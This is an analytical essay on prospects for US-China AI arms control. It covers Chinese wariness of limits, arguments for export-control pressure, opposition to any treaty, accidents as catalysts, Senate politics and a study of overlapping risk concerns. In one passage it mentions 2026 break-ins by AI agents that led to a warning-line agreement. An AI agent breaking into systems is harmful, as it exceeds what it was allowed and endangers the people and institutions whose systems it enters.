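China's reluctance to accept limits may come from being the weaker side. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) that Chinese strategists know little about arms control and see it as a tool the stronger party uses to undermine the weaker. Zhao told The Economist that they are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made Chinese officials wary of any deal that might slow the country's development or keep it in second place.

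The Soviet example is another reason for caution. In 2026 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, reminded a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had gradually learned to cooperate on nuclear risks after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for Moscow, according to QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

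In *View From Beijing*, Zhao (2020) thinks the United States will probably have to reassure China through confidence-building measures before it can expect effective nuclear arms control.

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, starts from a similar view of Beijing and recommends the opposite. The argument by McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, has four steps:

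1. Beijing worries more about falling further behind in AI than about terrorists getting hold of dangerous models.
2. It is only eight months behind and thinks it can catch up, so it will refuse limits that would stop it and use talks to seek relief from export controls.
3. Tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies this year.
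4. A China that far behind would fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would comply because superior American models might catch it cheating.

McGuire therefore wants talks limited to safety, alongside "maximum pressure" on chips. He calls it a gamble for Washington either to let China catch up and hope that it behaves well or to wait for a catastrophe to change Beijing's mind.

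The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth is speculative. If Zhao is right, a wider gap would make Beijing more suspicious of whatever Washington offered. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and proposed to hand them over to an international authority. As Kissinger and Allison recall, the Soviet Union rejected the plan and had its own bomb three years later. Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their arsenals only once the two arsenals were roughly equal. McGuire could answer that Moscow built its bomb without American equipment, while Chinese companies still depend on American computing power.

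Beall reports some evidence that pressure works. His Chinese counterparts complained about export controls, blacklists and limits on renting computing power, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk, according to Townhall (2026). He concludes that Trump's approach is working. But people who want sanctions lifted have good reason to propose a friendlier subject, and wanting to talk about risk does not mean they would accept a limit on AI.

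A lead can also make the stronger side more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. Chan still thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Before the Beijing summit in May, he hoped for official channels, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of incident information, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. By December the governments had agreed on a channel but published no guidelines, so his forecast has held up well.

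Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. They argue that the two countries want incompatible world orders and that AI will help decide which one prevails. They say China favours AI arms control partly because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party ignored them at home. They think inspectors couldn't catch the cheating, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They conclude that Washington should deny China chips, tools and expertise, and develop AI as fast as it can.

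Some of this is persuasive. A country that is behind gains from a freeze on the leader, and independent courts and newspapers make secret violations harder in the United States than in China. The claim about inspection is too sweeping, since inspectors can count chips even if they can't see what a model is for. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that makes this claim.) Their leading historical example, German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, doesn't support the claim either, because by their own account other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond.

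Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about what China wants. They say Beijing strongly prefers AI arms control, while McGuire says it is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful constraints. Both could be partly right, because China supports broad international rules that might slow the leader in AI but avoids specific limits on itself. Its position may also be changing. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was its first to give a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI, and Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, sees it as a move towards a more active role.

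In late 2026 Washington did much of what McGuire had recommended. It left chip controls out of its September proposal on AI incidents, and in November it restricted the remote access to chips that he had listed as a loophole. Beijing threatened to retaliate, but Xi still held a friendly meeting with Trump, so pressure and talks can evidently coexist for a few weeks. Nobody yet knows whether pressure will make China want limits, and Washington has applied it inconsistently. In May it reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy advanced chips.

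### A disaster, or a change at home

Many safety agreements followed accidents. "Sadly, the historical evidence suggests you only see real momentum after a tragic accident," Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist, citing the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear meltdown. The reasoning is that restraint requires immediate sacrifices and a danger nobody has experienced is easy to discount, so leaders act only when an accident makes the danger vivid and restraint easier to defend politically.

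McGuire accepts much of this, although he thinks it irresponsible to wait. He argues that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban missile crisis, and that Chinese leaders have not had a similar scare. This slightly overstates the case, because the United States and the Soviet Union observed an informal pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. In 1959 both also signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent and let each inspect the other's bases there. But these were small steps, and the more important agreements did come after the crisis.

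The kind of agreement that follows an accident also matters. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross borders. The convention is more like the AI incident channel than a limit on reactors. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents killed nobody and led to an agreement on a warning line, so the response has been roughly in proportion to the scare.

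An accident can also make things worse, or change nothing. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, the two militaries took 14 years to agree on rules for encounters in the air. An AI disaster could even start a conflict if a government mistook the failure for an attack, as Xiao fears. The 2024 promise also counts against the theory that a disaster would produce a treaty, because no AI accident preceded it.

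Changes in domestic politics have had mixed effects. After Trump replaced Biden, the two governments took 16 months to agree to new AI talks, but they did so without another change of president. Sun thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president gives Beijing an opening. But Trump may find other deals with China more rewarding. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a farm deal would help Trump in agricultural states after the midterm losses.

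A formal treaty would need the votes of 67 US senators. In May, Semafor asked three senators about an AI dialogue with China. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and feared it would use the talks to steal American technology. If even a dialogue divides Democrats, their gains in the midterms will not necessarily make a treaty easier to ratify.

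China has a different obstacle at home. According to The Diplomat, Zhao thought in 2020 that China's bureaucracy lacked the expertise to draft concrete arms control proposals. He suggested that outsiders could help train specialists. Training them would take time but would not depend on an accident or an election.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Evidence can partly settle whether China and the United States worry about the same dangers. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and technical reports for new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people.

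Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or the form of regulation each one discussed. Two of them then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled differences by discussion:

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
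| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; systems nobody can explain | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Controls on computing power and data; disclosure; liability; risk assessments; trial schemes |

The two countries agreed most on ordinary product safety, which has little to do with arms control. They agreed less on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. American documents discussed these at length. A Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft but dropped them from a later one, and a Chinese test of AI models grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. The two countries agreed little on controls over computing power, which a cap on large training runs would require.

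Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that government talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, two subjects that Bessent put on the agenda in 2026. They suggested leaving product standards to technical bodies and discussing computing power thresholds in unofficial talks first.

The study is a useful guide to topics but weak evidence about the chance of agreement. Its list of risks has no category for military use. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's AI order, which Trump later revoked. The study did not formally measure how consistently the researchers sorted the passages. Governments also sometimes agree that a problem exists but refuse to accept limits on themselves. Singer's examples suggest that the overlap on dangerous capabilities has grown since 2024, but nobody appears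 to have repeated the comparison.

### Facts, values and rungs

Analysts disagree partly about facts, starting with what happened in Geneva in 2024. McGuire says the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls. Sullivan, who served in the same administration as McGuire, acknowledges that the meeting had no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks for further work. All these accounts seem to come from the American side.

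The next session of the AI dialogue could help settle whether Beijing is serious. If China sends people who test models, and they discuss methods before chips, the sceptics' case will be weaker. Public statements are less informative. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, by aisafetychina, reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". But Ryan Fedasiuk, who worked in the Biden administration, suggested to The Economist that Beijing voices such concerns to make Americans look bad.

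Analysts fear different outcomes, so better facts would not resolve all their disagreements. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep the advantage in any escalation and treat losing it as the main danger. Kissinger and Allison think leaders' highest duty is to avoid a catastrophe, whoever is ahead. People who consider a world led by China nearly as bad as an AI disaster will accept a high risk of disaster to keep China from leading, even if they agree with everyone else about the odds. Xiao sees the American focus on winning the AI race as part of the problem.

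Analysts also sound further apart than they are, because they have different rungs of the ladder in mind:

| Analyst | Supports now | Doubts or opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao | Incident reports, crisis channels, technical exchanges | Waiting for full strategic trust |
| Sun | A wider version of the 2024 nuclear promise | Rushing into substantive military talks |
| Stokes and Remler | Military talks leading to shared norms | Unrealistic constraints on military innovation |
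| Singer | Exchanges on how to test models | Trading chips for safety promises; a grand bargain |
| McGuire | Narrow safety talks; the 2024 promise | Limits, until the American lead is wider |
| Kyle Chan | Official channels, non-binding guidelines | An AI treaty in the foreseeable future |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Unilateral controls on technology | Any AI arms control with China |

Apart from Dodge and Hochberg, all of them support some form of contact or agreement, and none expects a verified treaty soon. In practice, they differ mainly over whether modest measures lead to more ambitious ones. Xiao hopes that small steps will build trust, and Stokes and Remler think talks could move towards norms over time. McGuire doubts that the 2024 promise is a template for anything harder. He says nuclear launch is probably a "class of one", because there is no other military use in which both countries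 would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. A text from Beijing confirming the understanding that Bessent described in November would be the first good evidence against McGuire's view.

Some sceptics are wary of talks because they could lead to further commitments. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes dialogue but warns that it can drift into binding rules that constrain only the side that honours them. Past US-China agreements suggest that any drift is slow. The two militaries agreed on consultations in 1998 but took another 16 years to agree on their first rules for encounters at sea, which still aren't binding.
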